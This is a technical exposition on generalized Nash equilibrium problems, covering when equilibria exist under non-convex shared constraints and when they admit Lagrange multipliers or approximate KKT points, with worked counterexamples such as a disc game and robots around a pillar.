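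Adding a small term ε·x_i² to each player's cost makes every best response unique. One full round of responses is then a continuous map from D to itself. A fixed-point theorem that goes back to Eilenberg and Montgomery (1946) and Begle (1950) guarantees that such a map has a fixed point if the set is compact, contractible and locally well behaved. Player 1's move changes only x1 and player 2's changes only x2, so neither can undo the other's. Neither player therefore moves at the fixed point, which makes it a GNE of the modified game. As ε shrinks to zero, some sequence of these equilibria converges. Since the response intervals vary continuously, the limit is a GNE of the original game.

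When two players each choose one number, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem for a rectangle is enough. We enclose D in the rectangle whose base is the range of x1 in D, and map each point of the rectangle to the nearest point of D directly above or below it. Applying a round of best responses next gives a continuous map from the rectangle into itself. This map has a fixed point, which must lie in D and is the one we need.

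The argument works for every connected piece, so each piece contains at least one equilibrium. It also covers the robots with both rules, although the third assumption fails at (0.5, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.5). At these points, the upper limit that the safety rule sets on each probability equals the lower limit set by the other rule, so each response interval shrinks to a single point. The intervals shrink continuously, which is all the proof needs.

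The theorem assumes that C is non-empty. This can be hard to check, because finding a feasible point is NP-hard even for two players whose constraints involve only products of their choices.

### A ring-shaped region with no equilibrium

The shrinking argument relies on the range of player 1's choices having no gap. This always holds when each choice is a single number, but when a choice is a point in the plane, the range can have a hole.

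Suppose two robots move around a pillar at the origin. Robot 1 chooses a position x and robot 2 a position y, both within distance 2 of the pillar, and the shared constraint is x·y ≥ 1. This keeps each robot at least 1/2 away from the pillar and the two within about 76 degrees of each other as seen from it. Robot 1 minimises |x − Ry|² and robot 2 minimises |y − Rx|², where R is a quarter turn anticlockwise, so each robot's target is a quarter turn anticlockwise of the other robot.

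All the stated assumptions hold. The costs are convex in each robot's own position, the rule is linear in it, and robot 1 can always satisfy the rule strictly by moving in the direction of y. Robot 1's best response is always strictly anticlockwise of robot 2, except when robot 2 is exactly 1/2 from the pillar. In that case robot 1's only feasible position is in line with robot 2, at distance 2 from the pillar. Robot 2 then has room to move ahead, and does. The same holds with the roles reversed. Two robots less than a quarter turn apart cannot each be anticlockwise of the other, so the game has no equilibrium.

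The second slide fails because robot 1's possible positions form a ring around the pillar, and the centre of the ring is not one of them. Jordan and Kamgarpour's appendix uses a different argument for any number of players. Each player in turn moves to the centre of their feasible set, and a count of dimensions is supposed to show that only one point remains. This argument fails even for x1·x2 ≤ 0.15. When player 2 moves to the centre of their interval, player 1 is no longer at the centre of theirs, and the procedure ends on a curve from (0.5, 0.15) to (0.075, 0.5). The curve is contractible, so the conclusion still holds in this case. For three or more players who each choose one number, the published proof does not settle the question.

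### Two squares that touch at a corner

Jordan and Kamgarpour illustrate the third assumption with a region in which it fails. Both choices lie between 0 and 1, and the shared constraint is

(x1 − 1/2)(x2 − 1/2) ≥ 0.

The region consists of two squares, [0, 1/2] × [0, 1/2] and [1/2, 1] × [1/2, 1], which touch at (1/2, 1/2). At that corner both partial derivatives of the product (x1 − 1/2)(x2 − 1/2) are zero, and neither player can move strictly inside the region by changing only their own strategy. Player 2 can choose from [0, 1/2] when x1 is just below 1/2, but from all of [0, 1] when x1 = 1/2. If player 2 wants x2 to be as close to 1 as possible, their best response jumps from 1/2 to 1, so the fixed-point argument fails.

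An equilibrium still exists if the costs are continuous, and convex in each player's own choice. Each square, taken as a game of its own, has an equilibrium by Rosen's theorem. If the equilibrium of the lower square is not the corner (1/2, 1/2), it is also an equilibrium of the full game. A player gains options in the full game only if the opponent has chosen exactly 1/2. That player's own choice is then below 1/2, and it is the best in [0, 1/2]. Because the cost is convex, it cannot be lower anywhere in [1/2, 1], so the choice is also the best in [0, 1]. The same reasoning applies to the upper square.

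If the corner is the only equilibrium of each square, then when one player chooses 1/2, the other's best choice in both [0, 1/2] and [1/2, 1] is 1/2. The corner is therefore an equilibrium of the full game, so the third assumption is sufficient for existence but not necessary.

For example, suppose player 1 wants x1 = 1 and player 2 wants x2 = 0, with costs (x1 − 1)² and x2². The lower square gives (1/2, 0) and the upper one gives (1, 1/2), and both are equilibria of the full game. The corner is not an equilibrium, since player 1 would move from it to x1 = 1.

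### A region in two pieces

Their other example is the two-piece region described earlier, where the product (x1 − 1/2)(x2 − 1/2) stays between 1/111 and 1/11. The pieces are curved strips, one inside each of the two squares. Neither classical theorem applies, because the region is not convex and response sets can be empty. But the third assumption holds, because the product's partial derivatives are never zero in the region (the product itself is never zero there) and only one of the two bounds can bind at a time.

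Each strip must therefore contain an equilibrium. With the same costs as before, the equilibria are about (0.482, 0) and (1, 0.518). At (0.482, 0), player 2 has what they want, and player 1 cannot go higher without taking the product below 1/111. At (1, 0.518), player 1 has what they want, and the same bound stops player 2 from going lower. These equilibria are close to those of the touching squares, but there is now a gap between the strips in place of the corner that caused the problem.

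### Games with a potential

A potential game has an equilibrium even when C is not convex, provided that C is compact and the potential is continuous. The potential is a function P such that, whenever one player changes their choice, that player's cost and P change by the same amount. Under these assumptions, P has a minimum over C at some point x. This point is a GNE, because any feasible change that lowered a player's cost would lead to a point of C with a lower value of P. The argument does not need convexity, derivatives or a constraint qualification, so C may have holes or be disconnected.

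P need not change by exactly as much as a player's cost. Bongarti and Hintermüller (2025), in *Structure versus regularity of set-valued maps in convex generalized Nash equilibrium problems*, require only that when a player's cost falls by t, P falls by at least some positive amount that depends on t. They also remark that P need only be lower semicontinuous, meaning that it may jump down in the limit but not up.

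A game that Jordan and Kamgarpour use to test a learning algorithm shows both the strength of this method and its limit. Two players contribute efforts x1 and x2 between 0 and 1, under the rule x1·x2 ≤ 0.15, and both receive the payoff

(x1 + x2) − a(x1 − x2)² − b(x1² + x2²).

The terms reward joint effort, penalise unequal contributions and make high effort less worthwhile. Both players receive the same payoff, so its negative is a potential. With a = b = 1/4, each player always gains by doing more, so every point of the curve x1·x2 = 0.15 within the square is an equilibrium. The payoff is highest, at 0.725, at about (0.82, 0.18) and its mirror image, so minimising the potential finds only these two equilibria. The equal split, about 0.39 each, gives 0.70, the lowest payoff on the curve.

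Few games have a potential. The game with the two robots around the pillar does not, because the part of the costs that depends on both positions has opposite signs for the two robots.

### Regions without holes

Convexity can be weakened to a topological condition, acyclicity, without assuming a potential. A set is acyclic if it has no gaps or holes of any dimension, as measured by homology, an algebraic tool for counting them. All contractible sets, including discs and crosses, are acyclic, but a ring and a pair of separate points are not.

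Blagojević and Schütte (*Topology of the Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problem*, 2025) prove a theorem for shared constraints that resembles Rosen's, with "acyclic" in place of "convex". As in Rosen's proof with equal weights, let Γ(x) be the set of all y in the shared region C that minimise Σ_i J_i(y_i, x_-i), where J_i is player i's cost. A GNE exists if C is compact and acyclic, with some local regularity, the costs are continuous, and Γ(x) is acyclic for every x in C.

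The proof uses the set of all pairs (x, y) with y in Γ(x), and the two maps that send such a pair to x and to y. Eilenberg and Montgomery's 1946 theorem implies that the two maps agree on some pair. That pair has x = y, so x lies in Γ(x), and x is a GNE for the same reason as in Rosen's proof.

The condition on Γ(x) is the hard one to meet. In the joint-effort game, C is contractible and so acyclic. However, Γ(0, 0) consists of the two feasible points nearest to (1, 1), (0.82, 0.18) and (0.18, 0.82). A set of two separate points is not acyclic, so the theorem does not apply to this game, even though the game has a curve of equilibria. Jordan and Kamgarpour avoid the problem because they never minimise over all players' choices at once, and each player's own feasible set is convex.

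Blagojević and Schütte also have a version for individual constraints. It still requires response sets to be non-empty and vary continuously, but the players' choice sets and best-response sets need only be acyclic. In one example, player 1 picks a point in a square to minimise the smaller of the horizontal and vertical distances to player 2's point. The best responses form a non-convex cross through player 2's point. Debreu's original theorem already allows for this, since a cross is contractible.

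Their examples on real projective spaces go further. Such a space contains a loop that cannot be shrunk to a point, although the same loop travelled twice can be. Homology with suitable coefficients, such as the rational numbers, does not detect this loop, so the space can be acyclic without being contractible. Homology detects the hole around the pillar whatever the coefficients, and the conclusion fails in that example.

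### Choices that come in whole units

Many choices are discrete, such as whether a generator is on or off and how many trips a lorry makes. The feasible region then consists of separate points or pieces, and a player's response set is usually not convex either, so the fixed-point theorems above do not apply. *Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems with Mixed-Integer Variables* (2021) notes that much less is known about existence here than in the convex case.

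Even a simple game can have no equilibrium. Suppose two firms each choose standard A or B. Firm 1 wants the same standard as firm 2, while firm 2 wants a different one. Whatever they choose, one of them wants to switch. But if a regulator imposes a shared constraint that forbids the combination of firm 1 using B and firm 2 using A, both firms using B becomes an equilibrium, because firm 2 can no longer switch to A.

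The potential argument still works, and it is simpler if there are finitely many joint choices, since P then has a minimum. If players make improving moves one at a time, they must also end at an equilibrium, because each move lowers P and so no joint choice can recur. In the game with costs (x1 − 1)² and (x2 − 1/2)² and the limit x1 + x2 ≤ 1, suppose that player 1 can choose only 0 or 1 and player 2 only 0, 1/2 or 1. The sum of the costs is a potential, and its minimum is at (1, 0). But (0, 1/2) is also an equilibrium, since player 1 would exceed the limit by moving to 1. This equilibrium uses only half the capacity, whereas every equilibrium of the continuous game uses all of it.

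According to the 2021 paper on mixed-integer variables, Simone Sagratella built methods for mixed-integer games on this idea, using the fact that every minimiser of the potential is an equilibrium, though other equilibria can exist. Another approach lets players randomise. Ananduta and Grammatico (2021), in *Bregman algorithms for mixed-strategy generalized Nash equilibrium seeking*, replace each integer choice with a probability distribution over the possible values, leaving only continuous variables. An equilibrium in probabilities does not in general yield one in definite choices. For example, if no combination is forbidden, the two firms are in equilibrium when each tosses a fair coin, but no definite pair of standards is stable.

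When a game has no potential and players do not randomise, the usual approach is to search for equilibria. *Computing all solutions of Nash equilibrium problems with discrete strategy sets* (2015) gives a branching method that finds every equilibrium of an ordinary game with discrete choices. *Branch-and-Cut for Computing Approximate Equilibria of Mixed-Integer Generalized Nash Games* (2025) extends the search to games in which a player's constraints depend on the other players' choices. It also accepts approximate equilibria, at which a player could still gain a limited amount by changing strategy.

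## When does an equilibrium come with Lagrange multipliers?

An equilibrium has Lagrange multipliers if each player's constraints, with the other players' choices held fixed, satisfy a constraint qualification at the equilibrium. It is not enough for the joint region C to satisfy one. Many methods compute equilibria by solving all the players' KKT conditions together, so they cannot find an equilibrium that has no multipliers.

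*NashOpt* (2025) presents a Python library that turns the KKT conditions into equations and looks for a point that satisfies them all. The library assumes that a constraint qualification holds at the equilibrium, but does not check it. *Learning Dynamic Games for Cooperative Iterative Tasks* (2026) also computes candidate equilibria from the combined KKT conditions, and notes that without convexity some candidates may not be equilibria. Theorists can avoid this mismatch by defining an equilibrium as a point that satisfies every player's KKT conditions. *Stability of Lagrangian Generalized Nash Equilibriums* (2026) calls such a point a Lagrangian generalised Nash equilibrium and credits the concept to Rockafellar.

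### What a constraint qualification does

Consider one player's problem with the others' choices fixed. If x_i is the player's best choice, no direction in which the player can actually move lowers the cost to first order. These directions form the tangent cone T of the response set at x_i, so

∇_i J_i(x)·d ≥ 0 for every d in T.

The KKT conditions use the linearised cone L, the set of directions d with ∇_i g_j(x)·d ≤ 0 for every binding constraint j. By Farkas' lemma, multipliers exist exactly when ∇_i J_i(x)·d ≥ 0 for every d in L. The cone L contains every tangent direction but can be larger than T, and then at a best choice this inequality can hold on T and fail for some d in L. A constraint qualification is a condition on the constraints alone that rules this out.

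The cone L depends on the formulas for the constraints as well as on the set they describe. *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (2025) therefore applies the term "constraint qualified" to a set together with its representation. In the game with costs (x1 − 1)² and (x2 − 1/2)², suppose we replace x1 + x2 ≤ 1 by

(max(0, x1 + x2 − 1))² ≤ 0.

The feasible region is the same as before, so the equilibria are still the points (α, 1 − α) with α between 1/2 and 1. The new constraint function is convex and has a continuous gradient, but that gradient is zero at every feasible point. The KKT conditions therefore reduce to 2(x1 − 1) = 0 and 2(x2 − 1/2) = 0. Their only solution, (1, 1/2), is infeasible, so none of the equilibria is a KKT point.

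Slater's condition fails for the new formula because no point satisfies the formula strictly. The condition guarantees multipliers in an ordinary convex optimisation problem, but in a game it can hold for C even when some players have no multipliers.

### A disc with an equilibrium that has no multiplier

Let C be the unit disc, x1² + x2² ≤ 1, and let the costs of players 1 and 2 be (x1 − 2)² and (x2 − 1)². The disc is convex and its centre satisfies the constraint strictly, so Slater's condition holds for C. Inside the disc, player 1 can lower their cost by increasing x1, and player 2 by increasing x2. The equilibria are therefore the points of the quarter circle from (1, 0) to (0, 1), including both ends.

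At (1, 0), player 2 faces the constraint x2² ≤ 0. The only feasible choice is 0, which makes it the best choice. Player 2's first KKT condition is

2(x2 − 1) + 2λ_2·x2 = 0,

and at x2 = 0 it becomes −2 = 0, whatever the value of λ_2. No multiplier exists. In terms of the two cones, T contains only 0, whereas L is the whole line because the derivative of the constraint in x2 is zero.

Between the two ends of the arc, the players' multipliers are λ_1 = (2 − x1)/x1 and λ_2 = (1 − x2)/x2. Player 2's multiplier grows without bound as the equilibrium approaches (1, 0):

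| x1 | x2 | λ_1 | λ_2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 2.33 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.995 | 0.1 | 1.01 | 9 |
| 0.99995 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 99 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | none |

The shadow price explains the growth. Suppose player 1 stays at 1 and the limit on x1² + x2² rises from 1 to 1 + t. Player 2 can then move up to √t, which lowers their cost from 1 to (1 − √t)². For t = 0.01 the cost falls by 0.19, which is 19 times t. For t = 0.0001 it falls by 0.0199, which is 199 times t. This ratio grows without bound as t approaches 0, so the shadow price at (1, 0) is infinite.

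At (1, 0), player 2 can move only up or down, and both directions leave the disc. The joint region satisfies Slater's condition, since the centre of the disc is strictly feasible, and it satisfies the usual MFCQ at (1, 0), since the direction (−1, 0) leads strictly inside the disc. Neither condition helps player 2, because moving to the centre or in that direction changes x1, which only player 1 controls.

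Describing the disc by another smooth function does not help either. Let g be any differentiable function that is at most zero on the disc and equal to zero at (1, 0). Along the circle, g is largest at (1, 0), so its derivative along the circle is zero there. The circle is vertical at that point, so the derivative of g in x2 is zero.

Writing the constraint separately for each player solves the problem. Player 2's constraint can be written as the pair x2 ≤ √(1 − x1²) and −x2 ≤ √(1 − x1²), which at x1 = 1 becomes x2 ≤ 0 and −x2 ≤ 0. Player 2 then has a multiplier of 2 on the first inequality and 0 on the second. Player 1 needs the same pair with x1 and x2 swapped, because the square root has an infinite slope in x1 at x1 = 1. The players' multipliers then belong to different constraint functions, so we can no longer compare how much each player would gain from loosening one common limit.

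Shikhman shows that the equilibria constructed in Rosen's proof have multipliers if C satisfies Slater's condition. Each equilibrium solves a single convex problem on C, and dividing that problem's multiplier λ by player i's weight r_i gives player i's multiplier. In the disc game with equal weights, the equilibrium is about (0.89, 0.45), and both players' multipliers are √5 − 1, or about 1.24. A search for KKT points can find this equilibrium and all the others on the arc except the endpoints.

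### Six qualifications, from strongest to weakest

Bueno, Haeser and Navarro Rojas (2019), in *Optimality Conditions and Constraint Qualifications for Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems*, give six constraint qualifications from ordinary optimisation, each of which implies the next. We can use one in a game by applying it to each player's problem separately, with the others' choices fixed. In the table, "the gradients" are those of the binding constraints with respect to that player's own variables. Each example satisfies the condition in its row but not the one above it. In the first five examples, the player chooses one number z, and the condition is checked at z = 0.

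| Condition | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Linear independence (LICQ) | The gradients are linearly independent. | z ≤ 0 |
| Mangasarian–Fromovitz (MFCQ) | No combination of the gradients with non-negative weights, not all zero, equals zero. | z ≤ 0 and 2z ≤ 0 |
| Constant positive linear dependence (CPLD) | If some of the gradients have such a combination equal to zero, they also have one at every nearby point. | z ≤ 0 and −z ≤ 0 |
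| Cone continuity | Take all non-negative combinations of the gradients at nearby points. Any limit of these is also a non-negative combination of the gradients at the point itself. | z ≤ 0, −z ≤ 0 and z² ≤ 0 |
| Abadie's condition | T = L. | −z² ≤ 0 |
| Guignard's condition | Every cost gradient that passes the first-order test on T also passes it on L. | y ≥ 0, z ≥ 0 and yz ≤ 0, at (0, 0) |

MFCQ holds exactly when some direction leads strictly inside every binding constraint. In the last example, a player chooses two numbers, at least one of which must be zero. T is then the two positive half-axes, whereas L is the whole quadrant between them. A linear function that is non-negative on both half-axes is also non-negative on the quadrant, so Guignard's condition holds although Abadie's fails. The constraint z² ≤ 0 on its own satisfies none of the six conditions, and player 2 faces it at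 (1, 0) in the disc game.

The stronger conditions guarantee more than the existence of multipliers. Hamada, Hayano and Teramoto (2025), in *Constraint Qualification for Generic Parameter Families of Constraints in Optimization*, note that LICQ makes the multipliers unique and MFCQ keeps the set of possible multipliers bounded. The constraints z ≤ 0 and −z ≤ 0 violate MFCQ, and with a cost gradient of −1 they allow the multipliers (1, 0), (2, 1), (3, 2) and so on without bound. MFCQ also helps when the data are uncertain, since Robinson showed in 1982 that, together with a second-order condition, it limits how far the KKT solutions of an optimisation problem can move when the data change slightly.

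LICQ and MFCQ are also easier to check, because they involve only the gradients at one point, whereas Abadie's and Guignard's conditions require the tangent cone. However, the weaker conditions cover cases that do occur. Hamada and colleagues classified the typical forms of constraints that depend on up to four parameters, and found many in which Guignard's condition holds while LICQ, MFCQ and Abadie's condition all fail. In a game, each player's constraints also depend on parameters, which are the other players' choices.

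CPLD holds in the most common case, where the constraints are linear in each player's own choice. Their gradients in that choice do not vary with it, so any combination of them that equals zero at one point also equals zero nearby. Every equilibrium under such constraints therefore has multipliers. This includes all linear capacity limits, and also the two robots at the crossing, whose constraints are x1·x2 ≤ 0.15 and x1 + x2 ≥ 0.8. At (0.5, 0.3) robot 1's response set is a single point, like player 2's at the end of the arc, but it lies between two bounds with non-zero derivatives, 0.3 and −1. If robot 1's cost is (x1 − 1)², the multipliers can be 10/3 and 0, or 20/3 and 1, among infinitely many other pairs.

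The two squares that touch at (1/2, 1/2) are another example. Their shared constraint violates the playerwise MFCQ at that corner, but it is linear in each player's own choice, so any equilibrium there has multipliers.

### The weakest condition that always gives multipliers

Bueno and colleagues prove that Guignard's condition is the weakest that will do, if we impose it on each player's response set. Take any feasible joint choice x and assume that the constraint functions have continuous derivatives. The following two statements are equivalent:

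- for every player i, the response set C_i(x_-i), with its given description, satisfies Guignard's condition at x_i;
- for all costs with continuous derivatives that make x a GNE, x satisfies the KKT conditions.

If Guignard's condition holds for every player at a GNE, each player has multipliers, because their choice minimises their own cost over their response set. Conversely, suppose the condition fails for player i at a feasible point x. A known theorem of optimisation then provides a cost for player i that x_i minimises over the response set without satisfying the KKT conditions. If the other players have constant costs, every feasible choice is optimal for them, so x is a GNE without a full set of multipliers.

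The theorem covers all possible costs, but multipliers can still exist for particular costs when Guignard's condition fails. If player 2's cost in the disc game were x2², with its minimum at 0 instead of 1, the cost gradient at (1, 0) would be zero and any non-negative number would serve as player 2's multiplier. A modeller who knows the costs can therefore sometimes use a weaker condition than Guignard's, but no weaker condition on the constraints alone guarantees multipliers for every cost.

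### When the other players' choices also vary

The playerwise forms of CPLD and cone continuity compare a point with nearby points at which only player i has moved. A numerical method usually changes all the players' choices at once, so these conditions provide too little information about the points it passes through as it approaches an equilibrium. Bueno and colleagues therefore define joint versions, which still use each player's own gradients but compare them at all nearby joint choices.

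Suppose that player 1 faces the constraint x1·x2 ≤ 0 and player 2 has no constraint. At (1, 0), player 1's constraint becomes 0 ≤ 0, so every choice is feasible and the playerwise conditions hold. However, the constraint's derivative in x1 is x2, which takes both signs near zero. As x2 tends to zero, nonnegative multiples of this derivative can converge to any number, but at x2 = 0 every multiple is zero. The joint versions of cone continuity and CPLD therefore fail.

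The joint versions are always at least as strong as the playerwise ones, so they also guarantee multipliers at an equilibrium. For LICQ and MFCQ the two versions are the same, since neither condition involves nearby points. In ordinary optimisation, CPLD implies quasinormality, but in a game the joint version of CPLD does not imply the joint version of quasinormality. Quasinormality holds at a point if, whenever non-negative weights, not all zero, make the gradients of the binding constraints cancel, no sequence converging to that point violates every constraint with positive weight. Suppose player 1 faces x1 ≤ 0 and x2 − x1 ≤ 0. The derivatives in x1 are 1 and −1 everywhere, so joint CPLD holds at (0, 0), and equal weights make the derivatives cancel. But the points (1/k, 2/k) violate both constraints and converge to (0, 0), so joint quasinormality fails. This could not happen if x2 stayed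 at 0, because x1 would have to be both positive and negative.

Mallma Ramirez, Navarro Rojas and Ramos (2026), in *On Stationary Conditions and the Convergence of Augmented Lagrangian methods*, add five further joint qualifications and explain why the size of the multipliers matters. Suppose a method produces points that satisfy the KKT conditions ever more closely and converge to a feasible point. If their multipliers stay bounded, some subsequence of them converges to a set of multipliers for the limit point. The playerwise MFCQ keeps them bounded. On the arc of the disc, the points near the end point (1, 0) satisfy the KKT conditions exactly, but player 2's multipliers grow without bound, taking values such as 9 and 99, so they have no finite limit as the points approach (1, 0).

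### Conditions on the whole game

Shikhman instead takes each constraint's gradient in all the players' variables together. The whole-game LICQ requires these full gradients to be linearly independent for all binding constraints, shared and individual. In the disc game the full gradient is (2x1, 2x2), which is nonzero everywhere on the circle, so the whole-game LICQ holds at every feasible point. But at (1, 0) the gradient is (2, 0), and player 2's part is zero. The strongest condition in the table, applied to the whole game, therefore does not imply even the weakest one for each player.

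The whole-game LICQ does guarantee that, once the weights r_i are fixed, a normalised equilibrium has only one set of multipliers. In one of Shikhman's examples, the players minimise −x1 and −x2 subject to the shared constraints x1 + x2 ≤ 1, x2 ≤ x1 and x2 ≥ 0. At the equilibrium (1/2, 1/2), the first two constraints bind. Each player has only one variable, so the gradients of these two constraints cannot be linearly independent, and LICQ fails for both players. Player 1's multipliers can be any non-negative pair in which the first exceeds the second by 1, and player 2's can be any non-negative pair whose sum is 1. But with weights r_1 = 1 and r_2 = 2, the only multipliers for the normalised equilibrium are 3/2 and 1/2 for player 1, and 3/4 and 1/4 for player 2.

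Shikhman proves that the whole-game LICQ holds at every feasible point of a generic problem, meaning that the problems with this property form an open and dense set. A problem with the property keeps it under any sufficiently small change in its functions and their first two derivatives, and an arbitrarily small change is enough to give the property to a problem that lacks it. The result needs its own proof because an individual constraint does not involve the other players' variables, so some entries of its gradient are always zero and no permitted change can alter them.

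Equilibria without multipliers need not be rare, even though the whole-game LICQ usually holds. Suppose two players each choose one number, x1 and x2, and share one constraint. The whole-game LICQ fails only where the constraint function and both its partial derivatives are zero. These are three equations in two unknowns, so a small change in the function usually removes any solution. Player 2's gradient vanishes on the boundary where the function and its derivative in x2 are zero. These are only two equations, so a small change usually just moves the solution.

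If the disc becomes the ellipse x1² + 0.2·x1·x2 + x2² ≤ 1, the equilibrium at (1, 0) moves to about (1.005, −0.101), the rightmost point of the ellipse. Player 1 cannot go further right there, and player 2 has only one feasible choice and still has no multiplier. Any smooth region close to the disc also has a rightmost point, and player 1's preference for going right leads there. At the other end of the arc, a small change can restore the multipliers. If player 2's target falls from 1 to 0.99, the arc stops at about (0.14, 0.99), where both players have multipliers.

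Shikhman's example of an equilibrium without multipliers has the same cause. Player 1 chooses two numbers a and b and wants a to be large, while player 2 chooses c and wants c to be large. The shared constraints are

(a − c)² + (b − 1 + 2c)² ≤ 1 and a² + (c + 1)² ≤ 1.

The constraints describe a bounded convex region that satisfies Slater's condition, and (0, 0, 0) is an equilibrium. If c = 0, the second constraint forces a = 0, where its gradient in player 1's variables is zero. The gradient of the first constraint in (a, b) at the equilibrium is (0, −2). No combination of the two gradients can balance the cost gradient (−1, 0), so player 1 has no multipliers. Shikhman notes that this persists under arbitrarily small changes in the data.

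In a second stable example, both players have multipliers, but one of them is zero. Player 1 minimises (x1 − x2)², player 2 maximises x2, and the shared constraints are x1 ≥ 2·x2, x1 ≤ 1 and x2 ≥ −1. At the equilibrium (0, 0), the constraint x1 ≥ 2·x2 binds for both players. Player 1 would choose x1 = 0 even without this constraint, so λ_1 = 0, while λ_2 = 1/2. Strict complementarity therefore fails, and no positive weights satisfy r_1·0 = r_2/2, so the equilibrium is not normalised for any weights. A method that solves each player's KKT conditions can still find it. The same happens at (1/2, 1/2) and (1, 0) in the game with the linear limit x1 + x2 ≤ 1, where one player has a zero multiplier.

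### Fritz John points

There is a weaker system of conditions that every equilibrium satisfies without any qualification. It gives the cost gradient a weight μ_i of its own:

μ_i ∇_i J_i(x) + ∇_i g(x)ᵀ λ_i = 0, μ_i ≥ 0, λ_i ≥ 0, λ_i·g(x) = 0,

where μ_i and λ_i are not all zero. A feasible point that satisfies this system for every player is a Fritz John point. If μ_i is positive, dividing by it gives the KKT conditions for player i. At (1, 0) in the disc game, player 2 satisfies the system with μ_2 = 0 and λ_2 = 1.

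But a weight of zero removes the cost from the condition, and points that are not equilibria may then satisfy the system. With the squared capacity limit (max(0, x1 + x2 − 1))² ≤ 0, the constraint binds and has a zero gradient at every feasible point, so every feasible point is a Fritz John point. This includes (0, 0), where both players would like to increase their choices. The KKT conditions have the opposite problem in this game, since none of its equilibria satisfies them.

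Nie, Ranestad and Tang (2022), in *Algebraic Degrees of Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems*, prove that when the costs and constraints are generic polynomials, every Fritz John point is a KKT point, so every equilibrium has multipliers. This is consistent with Shikhman's stable example because the two results use different notions of a generic problem. Nie and colleagues give each player their own list of constraints, and their theorem also implies that there are only finitely many Fritz John points, whereas the disc game has a whole arc of them. If each player's constraint can vary independently of the other's, an equilibrium at which both constraints bind and player 2's gradient vanishes must satisfy three equations in two unknowns. With a shared constraint, the two constraint equations are the same, which leaves two equations in two unknowns. The theorem therefore applies to games with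 individual constraints, but not to a shared limit that binds for several players.

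## Can a method that drives the first-order error to zero reach every equilibrium?

No, it can miss equilibria even in small convex games. In ordinary optimisation, every local solution is the limit of points at which the error in the KKT conditions tends to zero, whether or not a constraint qualification holds. Most solvers rely on this when they stop as soon as the error falls below a small tolerance. Bueno and colleagues show that an equilibrium of a generalised Nash problem need not be the limit of such points, even when the problem is jointly convex.

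### Approximate KKT points

A feasible joint choice x is an approximate KKT point if there are joint choices x^k that converge to x, and non-negative multipliers λ_i^k, such that for every player i

∇_i J_i(x^k) + ∇_i g(x^k)ᵀ λ_i^k → 0 and min(λ_i^k, −g(x^k)) → 0,

with a separate minimum for each constraint. The minimum is zero exactly when the constraint holds, the multiplier is non-negative and at least one of the multiplier and the slack is zero. The points x^k may violate the constraints slightly, and the multipliers may grow without bound. If x has exact multipliers, we can take x^k = x for every k, so only equilibria without multipliers can fail to be approximate KKT points.

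Player 2's problem at (1, 0) in the disc game illustrates the definition for a single player. Player 2 minimises (x2 − 1)² subject to x2² ≤ 0, so the solution x2 = 0 has no multiplier. But at x2 = 1/k, the multiplier k − 1 satisfies the gradient condition exactly, and the constraint violation is only 1/k².

The general proof for one player uses a penalty. Let x̄ be a local solution, and on a small ball around it minimise

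J(x) + ½|x − x̄|² + (k/2) Σ_j max(0, g_j(x))².

A minimiser x^k exists because the ball is compact. As k grows, the penalty forces the minimisers towards the feasible region and the middle term forces them towards x̄. Once x^k is inside the ball, the gradient there is zero, so

∇J(x^k) + (x^k − x̄) + Σ_j k·max(0, g_j(x^k)) ∇g_j(x^k) = 0.

The middle term vanishes in the limit, and the numbers k·max(0, g_j(x^k)) are the multipliers we need. In a game, the same argument would require an equilibrium of the penalised game near x̄, which may not exist.

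### A game in which the error never falls below 1

In the counterexample of Bueno and colleagues, each of two players chooses one number and wants it to be as small as possible, so the costs are x1 and x2. The shared constraint is

x1²/2 − x1·x2 + x2²/2 ≤ 0.

The left-hand side is (x1 − x2)²/2, which is convex and is at most zero only if x1 = x2. Each player's only feasible choice is to match the other, so every point (t, t) is an equilibrium.

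The errors in the two gradient conditions are 1 + λ_1(x1 − x2) and 1 + λ_2(x2 − x1). The first is at least 1 if x1 ≥ x2, and the second is at least 1 otherwise. So the KKT error is at least 1 at every point for any non-negative multipliers, and none of the equilibria is an approximate KKT point.

This happens because one player's small move changes the other's constraint. At (1, 1), if player 2 stays at 1, player 1 can approach 1 through the choices 1 − 1/k with multiplier k, and the error is zero each time. Player 2 can do the same if player 1 stays at 1. But player 1's approach requires x1 < x2 and player 2's requires x2 < x1, so they cannot both approach this way at once. If both choose 1 − 1/k, then x1 − x2 = 0 and the constraint gradient is zero for both.

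If both numbers must also lie between 0 and 1, the equilibria are the points (t, t) with t in that range. The only approximate KKT point among them is (0, 0), where the lower bounds have multipliers of 1 that cancel the gradients of the costs.

Slater's condition on the joint region does not help. Suppose a third player chooses a number z to be as large as possible, and the shared constraint becomes z + (x1 − x2)²/2 ≤ 0. This region is convex, and z = −1 with x1 = x2 = 1/2 satisfies the constraint strictly. The equilibria are the points with z = 0 and x1 = x2, and the errors of players 1 and 2 are the same as before.

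As with exact multipliers, the result depends on the formula used to write the constraint. If we write x1 = x2 as the two linear constraints x1 − x2 ≤ 0 and x2 − x1 ≤ 0, every equilibrium has multipliers. *An Augmented Lagrangian Method for Quasi-Equilibrium Problems* reports the same failure for quasi-equilibrium problems, a broader class in which the feasible set depends on the solution.

### Small errors far from any equilibrium

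The error can also tend to zero at a point that is not an equilibrium. In another example from Bueno and colleagues, the costs are x1²/2 and x2²/2, and only player 1 has a constraint, x1·x2 ≤ 0. The only equilibrium is (0, 0). At (−1, 1/k) with multiplier k, player 1's gradient error is −1 + k·(1/k) = 0, player 2's is 1/k, and the slack is 1/k. These all tend to zero as k grows, so (−1, 0) is an approximate KKT point. A solver with a tolerance of 0.001 would accept (−1, 0.001), although player 1 could cut their cost from 1/2 to zero by moving to x1 = 0.

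The point passes because the test takes the smaller of the multiplier, 1000, and the slack, 0.001. Their product is 1, so a test on the product would reject it. Suppose that x is feasible, each player's costs and constraints are convex in their own choice, λ_i·(−g(x)) ≤ ε, and no change of x_i lowers J_i + λ_i·g by more than ε to first order. Then for any feasible alternative y_i,

J_i(x) ≤ J_i(y_i, x_-i) + λ_i·g(y_i, x_-i) − λ_i·g(x) + ε ≤ J_i(y_i, x_-i) + 2ε.

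Jordan and Kamgarpour prove such a 2ε bound for their playerwise convex games. With a strict enough test, a small error is therefore good evidence that a point is nearly an equilibrium, even in games where the error is large everywhere around some equilibria.

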